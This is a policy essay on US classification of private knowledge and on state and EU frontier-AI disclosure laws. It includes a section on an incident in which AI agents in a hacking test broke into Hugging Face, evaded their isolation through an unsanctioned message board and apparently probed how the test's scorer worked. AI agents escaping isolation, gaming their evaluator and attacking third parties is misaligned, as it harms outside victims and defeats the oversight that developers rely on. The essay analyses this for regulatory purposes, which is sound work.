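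Some of the results are probably classified. Order 14409 does not expressly classify them, and it allows officials to share assessments with developers and researchers. But a report describing which classified tasks a model solved would have to carry the benchmark's classification markings. Officials could probably safely release the finding that a model is covered, because it reveals much less. The lab can still publish its own cyber tests of the same model, as labs do in their system cards.

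The review comes closest to changing a lab's own secrecy when the government knows something about a commercial product that the people who built it may not be allowed to know. The lab can't decide to tell them, whereas in ordinary trade secrecy the company that owns a product decides which employees may know about it.

The lab still owns the model. The order makes the government's access subject to confidentiality and intellectual-property protections, and it does not bar the lab from releasing a covered model after the review. Under the ordinary rules, officials could classify the weights only if the government owned or controlled them, and temporary access gives officials little basis for claiming that it does. The lab can start selling a covered model to foreign customers within weeks, unless the Commerce Department sends another letter.

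## When governments classified privately made knowledge

As of late 2026, the US government could not legally classify most of what a frontier lab makes. The executive order on classification covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, or that someone produces for it, and this usually excludes a lab's weights and methods. Nuclear information is the exception, because a statute makes it secret no matter who creates it.

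The government's reach over private knowledge has changed before, though, sometimes quickly. In 1940, American physicists chose to withhold their own papers, and two years later their field came under military secrecy. In the late 1970s, the National Security Agency (NSA) pressured academic cryptographers, but they stayed largely free to publish.

### The ownership condition and the nuclear exception

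The ownership condition applies throughout the executive order because the order's definition of "information", in the National Archives text, repeats it. For example, officials may classify a collection of harmless facts if the combination reveals something sensitive, but not one that a private researcher assembles alone. The order defines 47 terms but not "control", which leaves officials some room for argument.

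President Carter's 1978 order was more explicit. It barred officials from classifying the product of private research that used no classified information unless the government acquired a proprietary interest in it. The House Committee on Government Operations quotes the clause in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a long study of how far such powers went.

The Atomic Energy Act's definition of Restricted Data does not depend on who owns the information. It covers "all data" on three subjects: atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Such data stays secret until the government declassifies it. In 1964 the staff of the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the nuclear programme, concluded that the definition covered work by people who had never taken part in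 any government nuclear activity.

Courts have hardly tested that reading. In March 1979, federal judge Robert Warren stopped a magazine called The Progressive from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, who wrote the article, had no access to classified documents and relied on public sources and interviews. The government argued that the danger lay in bringing the concepts together for the first time. Others published similar material that September, which ended the dispute before any higher court ruled. When a congressman suggested that the threat of the law mattered more than the law itself, an Energy Department lawyer replied that this "may very well be true".

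### Four pieces of a lab's work

If a lab trains a model with its own money on ordinary data, the government doesn't own the weights and didn't produce or pay for them. It controls them only under a very broad reading of "control", so officials can't classify them under the executive order.

The nuclear exception might still apply. Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI "Born Secret"?* that if people can extract nuclear weapons information from an open-weight model, the weights themselves may be Restricted Data. The developer of a closed model can filter its answers, so perhaps only the answers would be secret. Zhang and Henderson think this could be true even if the model derived the information from public sources, as Morland did. Their argument relies heavily on one district judge's preliminary ruling and covers only nuclear knowledge. But if a court accepted it, the lab might have to treat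 the whole model as secret, because information in a neural network is usually spread across a great many weights.

A training method would be even harder for the government to classify. It has nothing to do with uranium, and the executive order also bars classifying basic research that isn't clearly related to national security. If the lab applied for a patent on the method, a defense agency could have the Patent Office impose a secrecy order, but a lab that relies on trade secrecy has no reason to apply.

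Results on the government's classified cyber benchmark are the easiest to classify because officials produce them. Deciding what the lab may do with them is harder. If officials showed cleared staff which tasks a model had solved, and the staff used those tasks to train the model not to solve them, the new weights might contain classified information in another form. A careful lab would use its own tests to fix the model instead.

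The order also covers a model that a lab adapts under a defense contract, because the lab produces it for the government. Developments Today's *Opening the Vaults* quotes an official on a Pentagon plan to let vetted companies train models on classified data inside government-controlled systems. Only the adapted copy would then be classified.

The status of what engineers learn while doing classified work is uncertain. Under the order, a contractor who creates something that seems to need classification must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. If an engineer found a better training technique during that work, the agency could argue that the lab had produced it for the government, even though the lab would want to use it in its next commercial model. This is probably the most likely way for classification to spread to a lab's own methods. It may not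 happen often, since the government's oversight office had seen no use of an earlier version of the clause in that version's first 21 months.

### Fission and the Manhattan Project

Scientists at the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Chemistry in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in late 1938, and the news quickly spread around the world. The discovery suggested that a chain reaction and a bomb of unprecedented force were possible. American scientists argued about whether to keep publishing, and many resisted secrecy at first. In April 1940 they agreed among themselves to hold back papers that might help Germany.

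The scientists asked for secrecy before the state required it. The state gained leverage later, through the money and factories of the Manhattan Project, which began in August 1942 and imposed tight military security. The government also secured control over uranium ore and required everyone on the project to assign it their rights to any invention.

The basic discovery was already known abroad, and the physicists' silence also revealed information. Early in 1942, a young Soviet physicist, G. N. Flyorov, noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing on fission and that Enrico Fermi, Leo Szilard and other leading physicists no longer appeared in them. He wrote to Stalin that the Americans were working in secret and that the Soviet Union should build a uranium bomb without delay. That October, Igor Kurchatov agreed to lead a Soviet project. A lab that suddenly stops publishing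 on a promising technique may give its rivals the same kind of hint.

After the war, many of the physicists wanted a return to openness. Fermi warned that the United States would lose its scientific superiority unless research was free. The first draft of the postwar atomic energy bill, in December 1945, promised "free dissemination of basic scientific information". After revelations of Soviet spying on the American and Canadian projects, the senators renamed the section on "Dissemination of Information" as "Control of Information" and created the category of Restricted Data. Richard Hewlett, the Energy Department's chief historian, wrote in a study for the House Committee on Government Operations that House conservatives wanted to go much further, and that the bill survived one crucial vote by nine votes.

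The senators knew that secrecy would only delay other nations. Their report called the secrets matters of science that those nations "can and will discover". The Commission freed large areas of physics and biology from secrecy in August 1948, and in 1954 Congress let private companies see some Restricted Data if they followed the government's security rules. But the government kept permanent control of the central knowledge. The war and the bomb probably contributed more to that control than the physicists' voluntary restraint did, since the government had paid for nearly everything it later kept secret.

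### The cryptographers and the NSA

Cryptography was a government speciality until the 1970s, when university researchers began publishing strong new ways to encrypt messages. The NSA, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, feared that foreign governments would adopt better codes or learn how to attack American ones.

This time the state asked for secrecy with little legal authority to require it. On April 20, 1977, two NSA officials told the National Science Foundation, which funds university research, that a presidential directive gave their agency control over cryptographic work. The foundation's staff replied that they had checked and found no such directive for research. The officials said they would have to get a law passed.

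Instead, pressure came through existing laws. Wallerstein (1982), *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, describes a 1977 letter warning a professional society that presenting papers at its symposium might break arms-export law. The writer, Joseph Meyer, gave only his home address but worked for the NSA, though a Senate committee found that he had acted on his own. The society held the symposium anyway, and professors presented some of their students' papers so that the presenters would have their universities' legal backing. The NSA itself used secrecy orders on two patent applications but withdrew the orders after protests.

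Research funding gave the government a subtler means of control. In August 1980 the National Science Foundation told Leonard Adleman, a computer scientist, that it would not fund parts of his proposal. The next day Admiral Bobby Inman, director of the National Security Agency, called to offer his agency's funding instead. Adleman refused, partly because he worried about what would happen if the agency wanted to classify his work. The foundation funded him that December, on the condition that it could review potentially classifiable results for up to 60 days before he published them. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology objected to the same terms for his colleague Ronald Rivest and negotiated different wording.

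Meanwhile a nine-member study group, which included the NSA's general counsel, looked for a compromise. It rejected compulsory review and proposed letting authors send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to journals. An author who disagreed with the agency could appeal to a panel of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals had to take part or comply.

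By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers under the voluntary system. It saw security problems in only two and resolved both with the authors. The agency was still dissatisfied, because a single "blockbuster" paper might slip through. George Davida, the study group's only dissenter, feared that voluntary review would become compulsory.

Open research mostly prevailed. Inman had told the journal *Science* that he would like the NSA to have the power over cryptography that the Atomic Energy Commission had over nuclear physics, but the agency never gained it. However, the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) noted that officials had used export rules to restrict what researchers could present at open meetings inside the United States, because foreigners might attend.

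Martin Hellman of Stanford gave a good reason for the outcome. He argued that weak public codes gained the NSA little, because only developing countries still lacked secure encryption equipment and they were catching up. The United States had the most to lose from weak codes because it was the most computerised country. Knowledge of encryption was already spreading, and a growing number of businesses needed it.

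### SILEX and the centrifuge companies

Uranium enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235, which can fuel a reactor or, at high concentrations, a bomb. In 1960 several American companies wanted to research the gas centrifuge, a cheaper way to enrich uranium. The Atomic Energy Commission could not easily refuse, because private companies in Western Europe had done much of the recent work. It offered the firms access to its classified data if they accepted its security rules and let the government use their inventions in return for a royalty.

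The Commission's staff saw that a company could avoid the rules by declining the government's data. In April 1961 the Commission extended the terms to centrifuge work whether or not a company wanted its data. By 1964 the Commission's own contractors were far ahead of private industry, and the staff proposed ending private access altogether. Davida's fear was reasonable, because in this field optional terms had become mandatory within a year.

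The US government applied the exception to a foreign invention called SILEX, short for separation of isotopes by laser excitation. The Australian company Silex Systems began developing the process in 1992. Its lasers excite the uranium hexafluoride molecules that contain uranium-235, which helps separate them from the rest. In 1996 USEC, an American enrichment company, bought the right to evaluate and develop the process. On June 26, 2001, the Federal Register (2001), the government's official journal, announced that the Energy Secretary had classified parts of it as privately generated Restricted Data.

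Secrecy News (2001), a newsletter on government secrecy, reported that the government asked for this secrecy and the owners didn't contest it. Officials feared that the process could help someone enrich uranium for weapons as well as power plants. Critics had objected to classifying private information at all, and a 1998 regulation had added some safeguards in response. Only the Energy Secretary or the deputy could classify such information, in writing and with public notice.

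The companies had reasons to agree. A firm that hopes to sell enrichment technology in the United States needs government licences at almost every step. USEC's deal also required a new agreement between Australia and the United States, according to Laser Focus World's *Fuel-enrichment method garners GE contract*. The basic idea was not wholly foreign, since Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, had explored it decades earlier, according to the same magazine's *Silex uranium-enrichment scheme may not be mature enough for practical use*.

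The inventors still licensed the process to General Electric after it was classified, and its details were proprietary as well. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission later licensed a General Electric-Hitachi plant in North Carolina that would use the process. FAS was among the groups that objected, arguing that the process might help nuclear weapons spread.

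Governments have rarely classified privately made knowledge. Secrecy News first called the SILEX case unique, then corrected itself after an Energy Department official recalled at least one other, involving a similar laser technology.

### What has changed since then

The table compares the three precedents with the frontier labs in late 2026.

| Question | Fission | Cryptography | SILEX | Frontier AI |
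|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who wanted secrecy? | The scientists, then the state | The NSA | The Energy Department | The labs for their methods; officials for their cyber test |
| What was the state's leverage? | War, money, then a statute | Grants, export and patent law | The Atomic Energy Act and licences | Export law and government contracts |
| Was the knowledge abroad? | The discovery, but not the bomb | Largely | Yes, with a willing Australian owner | Much of it, with close and unwilling rivals |
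| Who paid for the work? | Mostly the state, from 1942 | Partly the state | Private companies | Mostly private investors |
| Who else wanted to use it? | Nobody at first | Businesses | Power companies | A very large public |

The NSA used federal grant funding as leverage over Adleman, but a lab that can raise tens of billions of dollars on the stock market doesn't need a federal grant. Such a lab also has more political influence than a professor. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that the White House called off the signing of its May draft after an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and other technology figures. The version Trump signed in June gave companies significant influence over which models the review would cover, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*.

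Foreign competition also weakens the case for classification. The Soviet Union did not test an atomic bomb until 1949, whereas DeepSeek estimated that it was only months behind the best American models. SILEX was also foreign, but its owners accepted American rules because they wanted to do business in the United States. Chinese labs have no such reason to keep American secrets, and some publish their weights. Floyd Abrams, a press lawyer, told the House committee in 1980 that information "once public cannot effectively" become secret again, which applies even more strongly to weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

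Secrecy about atomic bombs cut off no customers, because only the government was buying them. But a lab couldn't sell a classified model to the public, and defenders who use the model to repair software would also lose access. Wallerstein similarly argued that too much secrecy about cryptography could harm national security by depriving businesses of protection.

Some of the old conditions still hold. Meyer argued that publishing a paper could be an illegal export, and the Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic similarly treated answering a foreigner's question as one. According to Just Security, frontier models can probably generate technical information that export law already controls, so the government has a stronger basis for regulating some answers than it had for stopping a mathematics lecture.

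The NSA is again running a voluntary review, this time of AI models' cyber abilities. The 2026 arrangement gives outsiders less protection than the 1981 one did. Under the 1981 arrangement, cryptographers knew the procedure and could take disagreements to a panel on which the NSA's appointees were a minority. The White House hasn't published the framework for AI models, and its order provides no appeal.

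Wallerstein thought the cryptography arrangement would be hard to copy because the field was unusual. It had a few dozen researchers who mostly worked with one another, fewer than 100 papers a year, an agency that understood the subject, and very few papers that caused trouble. The number of frontier labs is just as small, and the NSA understands hacking. But a new frontier model is much more likely than a mathematics paper to have a dangerous ability, so reviewers may find problems far more often than two times in 46. If they do, officials might become less willing to rely on cooperation.

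The most plausible route to classifying the labs' own work is therefore a new statute modelled on the Atomic Energy Act. A president could delete the ownership condition from the executive order, but an order alone would do little to bind researchers who never signed a secrecy agreement. The House committee warned in 1980 that cryptography might become "born classified" through regulations or agreements while Congress waited. Cryptography did not, but regulations and agreements have already begun in AI.

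Such a statute would face constitutional challenges. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) found that equal protection posed few obstacles, but that the right to fair procedure would require the government to define clearly when developers gain a legal interest in their models.

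## Laws that compel disclosure

Only Congress could pass a law classifying the labs' own work, and it has not done so. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require labs to disclose some of what they know, mostly about risks. Labs must explain how they guard against catastrophes and report certain accidents, but they can usually keep their designs secret.

### Four laws side by side

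California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York and Illinois copied much of it. Its text, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, covers any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or single calculations. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's best chip could do in 2023, would need

10²⁶ / 10¹⁵ = 10¹¹ seconds,

which is about 3,200 years. Ten thousand such chips would need about four months. Most duties fall only on large developers, whose revenue passed $500 million in the previous year.

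A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits unsupervised, or the model's escape from control. With each new model, the developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, which it can do in a system card.

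New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The original bill allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first offense and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, lowered these limits to $1 million and $3 million. Illinois followed with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

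The EU's AI Act covers companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk". These have applied since August 2, 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, and include assessing the risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model against theft. A voluntary code of practice, the European Commission's *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025), explains the duties in more detail, and companies can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

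| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Who is covered? | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | The same, if the model has some link to New York | The same as California | Providers of general-purpose models; extra duties for systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
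| What must they publish? | Risk framework; a report with each new model | The same | The same, plus a redacted audit report | Summary of training data; under the code, summaries of risk documents where needed to limit the risk |
| What goes only to officials? | Incident reports; regular summaries of risk from internal use | The same | The same | Incident reports; full risk reports; technical documentation on request |
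| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
| Allowed redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other legal duties | The same | The same, even in the officials' copy of the audit | Under the code, sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards |
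| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The state laws are weaker for companies with little revenue. A startup that has raised billions but sells nothing must report incidents once its model passes the computing threshold, but it doesn't have to publish a framework. It also faces no fine for failing to report, because the penalties apply only to large developers.

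### What a lab may black out

Under the three state laws, the lab decides what to redact from the documents it publishes, without needing an official's approval beforehand. It must keep the full text for five years and, as far as the reason for redacting allows, describe the nature of each redaction and explain why it was made.

One permitted reason for withholding information is US national security. A lab's lawyer can now cite it without a classifying official's authority or access to intelligence about foreign threats. As with classification, avoiding embarrassment is not a permitted reason.

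California also lets only state staff "with a specific need to know the information" see a lab's reports on the risks of using its models internally, and Illinois uses the same phrase. The state guards a company's secrets, almost the reverse of facility clearance, in which a company guards the government's. It does so without classification markings or security clearances.

From 2028, Illinois will require every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year and let the auditor read the unredacted text. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the audit requirement the first in the country. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the lab, and the lab can't make payment depend on the result. The lab may forbid the auditor to take notes or make copies, and may require the auditor to read everything on its premises, much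 as intelligence agencies do with compartmented documents.

The lab must publish the audit report within 30 days but can redact it first, and the state's emergency agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy. The statute exempts unredacted audit reports held by officials from freedom of information requests, but it doesn't require labs to provide them. An auditor whom the lab pays and can choose not to rehire the next year will therefore normally know more than the officials who enforce the law.

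### The attack on Hugging Face

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR reported on August 26 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the test's scorer worked.

SB 53 was in force at the time. It requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident", and it defines four kinds:

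- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to bring out such behavior, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

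Nobody is known to have died or been hurt in the attack, and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion, so deception is the only criterion that could plausibly apply. The agents could communicate through the message board despite OpenAI's attempt to keep them apart. It is less clear whether they deceived OpenAI, or whether the breach showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The test was meant to bring out hacking, not secret cooperation, so its purpose doesn't settle the question either. A lawyer could argue either way, and OpenAI had to make the first decision about whether the incident met the criterion.

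The European rules are uncertain for different reasons. Under the code, a signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. But under the Act, an incident is serious only if it leads to serious consequences, such as harm to health or property. The Act also excludes models that a company uses only for research before putting them on the market, and Nolan reported that one of the models behind the attack was unreleased. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the law firm act legal, supports covering unreleased models, because it interprets the code's reporting commitments as applying throughout a model's life.

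OpenAI found on July 20 that its agents had probably carried out the attack, according to its August 2026 technical report. If the legal deadlines for disclosure ran from that discovery, they would have fallen on these dates.

| Law | In force in July 2026? | Who had to be told? | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Yes | The Commission's AI Office | July 25 |
| California SB 53 | Yes | The state's Office of Emergency Services | August 4 |
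| New York RAISE Act | No | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | July 23 |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | The emergency agency and the attorney general | July 23 |

The reporting period might have started earlier. According to Nolan, OpenAI researchers said at a security conference in August that the behavior began in early May, when agents struggling with their tasks started leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. Under SB 53, the period starts when the developer discovers the incident. Under the New York and Illinois laws, it will start when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so a lab will be less able to delay reporting by investigating further.

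Outsiders can't find out whether OpenAI filed a report in California, because such reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The public learned about the incident through disclosures and investigations that none of the four laws required. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI then described the incident at the conference and let METR and Redwood Research investigate, and all three published reports on August 26.

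The laws also don't require a lab to warn the victim. Under SB 53, labs send urgent reports to "an authority", such as the police, and routine ones to the Office of Emergency Services. Hugging Face happened to notice the attack on its own, but Services Australia learned about the Medicare intrusion only when OpenAI wrote to it. SB 53 would probably not have led to an earlier warning, since the agent's reading program files and writing a small test file hardly counts as a critical safety incident.

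Some of OpenAI's duties in July depended less on definitions. It had to follow its published framework, which SB 53 requires to cover the risks of models that its own staff use. It also had to send the state regular summaries of any assessment it made of those risks, and it could not make materially misleading statements about the risks. A regulator might find it easier to prove that a lab broke its own framework than that an incident fitted one of the four definitions.

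### What the laws leave secret

SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 don't require developers to disclose a model's architecture, size, training data or training method, even confidentially to a state. They do require developers to describe in their frameworks how they secure unreleased weights against theft.

The laws are narrow enough that a lab may not have to report even the theft of a model. If a foreign intelligence service copied a lab's best model and nobody was hurt as a result, SB 53 would not require an incident report. The EU's code would require one from a signatory within five days, because it counts the theft of weights as a reportable breach.

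The EU also requires more detail about the model itself. An annex to the AI Act requires providers to document a model's architecture, number of parameters, training methods and computing power. Commitment 1 of the code, published by the European Commission, requires signatories to keep this documentation up to date. The AI Office can request it but must protect any confidential information it contains. Companies that build products on the model get a shorter version. OpenAI refused to publish GPT-4's size in 2023, but the AI Office could now demand the size of any current OpenAI model on the European market.

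Confidential filings leave the public uninformed, but they may make it easier for a lab to report. Suppose that a lab considers only money and has to decide whether to report an incident. It will report if

pF > C,

where p is the chance that the attorney general would find out anyway, F is the fine for silence and C is the cost of reporting. With a fine of $1 million and a 20% chance of discovery, the lab reports only if doing so costs less than $200,000. News that a model had slipped its controls could cost a company seeking a trillion-dollar valuation far more than that, whereas a confidential form costs little. The EU's fines could support more publicity. For a lab with $30 billion in turnover, the maximum is $900 million, and the same calculation gives $180 million.

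The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown think tank, has proposed a different division between public and private information. It wants labs to publish the specifications that define how their models should behave and enough test evidence for outside experts to judge whether the labs follow their frameworks. It also wants the public to know who has access to the most dangerous capabilities. A government body would receive more sensitive information about new capabilities and incidents. SB 53 falls short of this because it requires only summaries of assessments. It does make labs publish any general conditions on a model's use, which should cover the outline of an access tier but not the names of approved customers.

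### What employees may disclose

The state laws protect some employees who report dangers. Under SB 53, no company policy or contract may stop employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents from telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. This overrides the nondisclosure agreement that an employee signs to enter a compartment. CSET quotes an open letter in which lab employees complained that ordinary whistleblower law protects only reports of illegal activity. SB 53 also covers dangers that break no law.

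An employee who sues over retaliation must show that the protected report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with directors at least once a quarter.

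But the law protects only reports to officials, managers with authority over the employee, and colleagues with authority to investigate the problem. It does not protect reports to outside evaluators, researchers at other organisations or journalists. Tomek Korbak says OpenAI told him he was fired because of how he had communicated with METR, but SB 53's special protection would probably not cover those conversations. Mikita Balesni's question to a board member might qualify if a court decided that the board member had authority over him and that the danger was specific and substantial enough. OpenAI says the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns.

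### Evidence of compliance

There is little evidence so far, partly because the laws are new and partly because they keep so much confidential. The first official evidence should come from California's Office of Emergency Services, which must report on the incidents it has reviewed. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first report as due on January 1, 2027. The report can contain only anonymised and aggregated information, and because there are so few frontier labs, the office may have to be vague to avoid identifying one.

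Outsiders can check a company's conduct against its published documents. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI treated as high-risk in cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards against misaligned behavior that its framework required. OpenAI denied the violation and said its framework required those safeguards only for models that could also act independently for long periods. This argument could take place in public because SB 53 makes a published framework binding. The dispute also gives labs a reason to write vaguer frameworks, because vague commitments are harder to break.

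California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which counts the Hugging Face attack among 80 incidents, may test how much weight courts give to such facts. An award of $1 million per incident would total $80 million, less than 0.01% of OpenAI's $852 billion valuation. The state would have to show that the incidents meet SB 53's definitions, show that OpenAI broke its framework, or rely on other laws. No court is known to have fined a lab under SB 53.

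The European Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until August 2, 2026, a year after their duties began. It can demand documents, but it doesn't have to announce its requests, and none addressed to a frontier lab appears to be public. CSET judged that the requirements in the safety chapter of the EU's code go far beyond current industry practice, but outsiders can't yet tell how fully the signatories have met them.

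### Shareholders, Congress and automated research

A company that sells shares to the public must disclose much that these laws leave out. Its registration statement must describe its business, finances and main risks, and investors can sue over material errors or omissions. Anthropic had to meet these rules before its listing in November 2026, and OpenAI will have to if it lists its shares. Competitors can use a lab's spending on research and computing power to estimate roughly how large its training runs could be. A company can often redact immaterial details from the contracts it files if it normally keeps those details private.

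Listed companies must also disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, though the US attorney general can delay disclosure on grounds of national security or public safety. This rule would probably cover the theft of a listed lab's best weights, which SB 53 doesn't cover unless someone is hurt. The rule fits an attack like the one on Hugging Face less well, because it covers breaches of the company's own systems.

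Securities law protects investors, so it doesn't require a company to disclose a danger that has no material effect on the business. A company also may not include classified information in its filings. If officials classified part of a lab's main model, shareholders would lose information about the asset they had paid for, so a listed company has a financial reason to keep work that might be classified in a separate team.

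Congress could write a national disclosure law. Nolan mentions the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill co-sponsored by Lori Trahan that would put oversight of frontier AI under a civilian-led federal framework. The coming Democratic majorities should help the bill, but it would still need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the groups that asked the White House to publish its review framework, has proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that this would give Washington a closer look at AI's role in development. Under current state law, a lab could probably hand most of its research to its own models without disclosing it. If this caused no death, damage or escape from control, the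 lab would have no incident to report. It would have to send the state a summary only if it assessed the catastrophic risk of the change, and the public would not see that summary.

A lab that disclosed what share of its research is done by models would reveal little about its methods, but it might reveal a commercial advantage. Companies could also define the share in ways that suited them, so regulators would need a common definition and probably a few supporting facts, such as how much computing power automated research uses.

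### Leaks, paperwork and federal preemption

One objection is that every disclosure also reaches adversaries. A published framework could show a hostile state which abilities a lab tests for, and a state emergency agency's file of incident reports would be an attractive target for hackers. The current laws keep this risk fairly small by requiring little information. A report under SB 53 contains the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. The EU's technical documentation would be much more valuable to a thief, so the objection is stronger there.

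CSET adds that the government may sometimes want ambiguity about new capabilities, at least until it has worked out a response, but warns that too much official secrecy could cause international mistrust. Delaying disclosure for a fixed period would give the government time to respond while limiting secrecy. For example, California could publish each incident report after a year unless the lab persuaded an official that publication would still do harm.

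Paperwork is a weaker objection for the largest companies. SB 53 notes that the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, and it accepts system cards that they publish anyway. Different deadlines are a nuisance, but a lab can meet the strictest one everywhere. The audits in Illinois will cost more. An auditor needs people who understand frontier models, and many of those people work for the labs or have financial ties to them.

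Some companies and federal officials would prefer one national rule to a different law in each state. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order intended to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts in broadband funding, according to IAPP. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the department would have to persuade a court that federal law or the Constitution overrides it. Labs could also argue that forced reports violate their freedom of speech. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled categories of content such as hate speech. SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose facts and plans, which courts have been more willing to let governments demand, but it also requires judgements about risk.

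The state laws allow for a federal standard. California can accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting standard, even if the reports go only to the federal government. New York will also accept one but will require copies of the reports at the same time. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the Illinois law also requires the federal standard to include equivalent independent audits. The Super Intelligence Force's planned warning system could become such a standard if it were binding and at least as strict. California might then stop receiving reports from the labs, and the White House could keep them as private as it keeps its review framework.

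SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. If an agency's contract for classified work barred a lab from telling others about an incident, California could lose its right to the report. This exception matters little while the labs' classified work is small, but it would matter more if that work expanded.

### Disclosure inside classified programmes

The government must also disclose information about its own secret programmes, but only to people allowed to see it. The Pentagon reports on its special access programs to the defense committees of Congress every year. It must notify the committees at least 30 days before starting a new one, although it can limit information about the most sensitive ones to the committees' leaders. Employees of intelligence agencies can take urgent concerns to an inspector general and, through a set procedure, to the intelligence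 committees.

These overseers can ask what a programme is for, what it costs and how it works, and Congress can refuse to fund it. By contrast, California's SB 53 entitles the state's Office of Emergency Services only to a summary of a lab's risk assessments and gives it no right to inspect the lab or stop a project.

The public, by contrast, gets more information about frontier models than about secret government programs. SB 53 requires labs to publish their frameworks and a report on each new model, whereas the government may not even acknowledge that a special access program exists. Members of Congress who learn classified information can say little about it publicly. In 2011, two years before Edward Snowden's leaks, Senator Ron Wyden warned that Americans would be stunned to learn how their government was secretly interpreting a surveillance law, but he couldn't tell them what the interpretation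 was.

SB 53 also has no equivalent of the 25-year rule for classified records. It sets no date for publishing the unredacted version of a document, and after five years the lab may destroy it.
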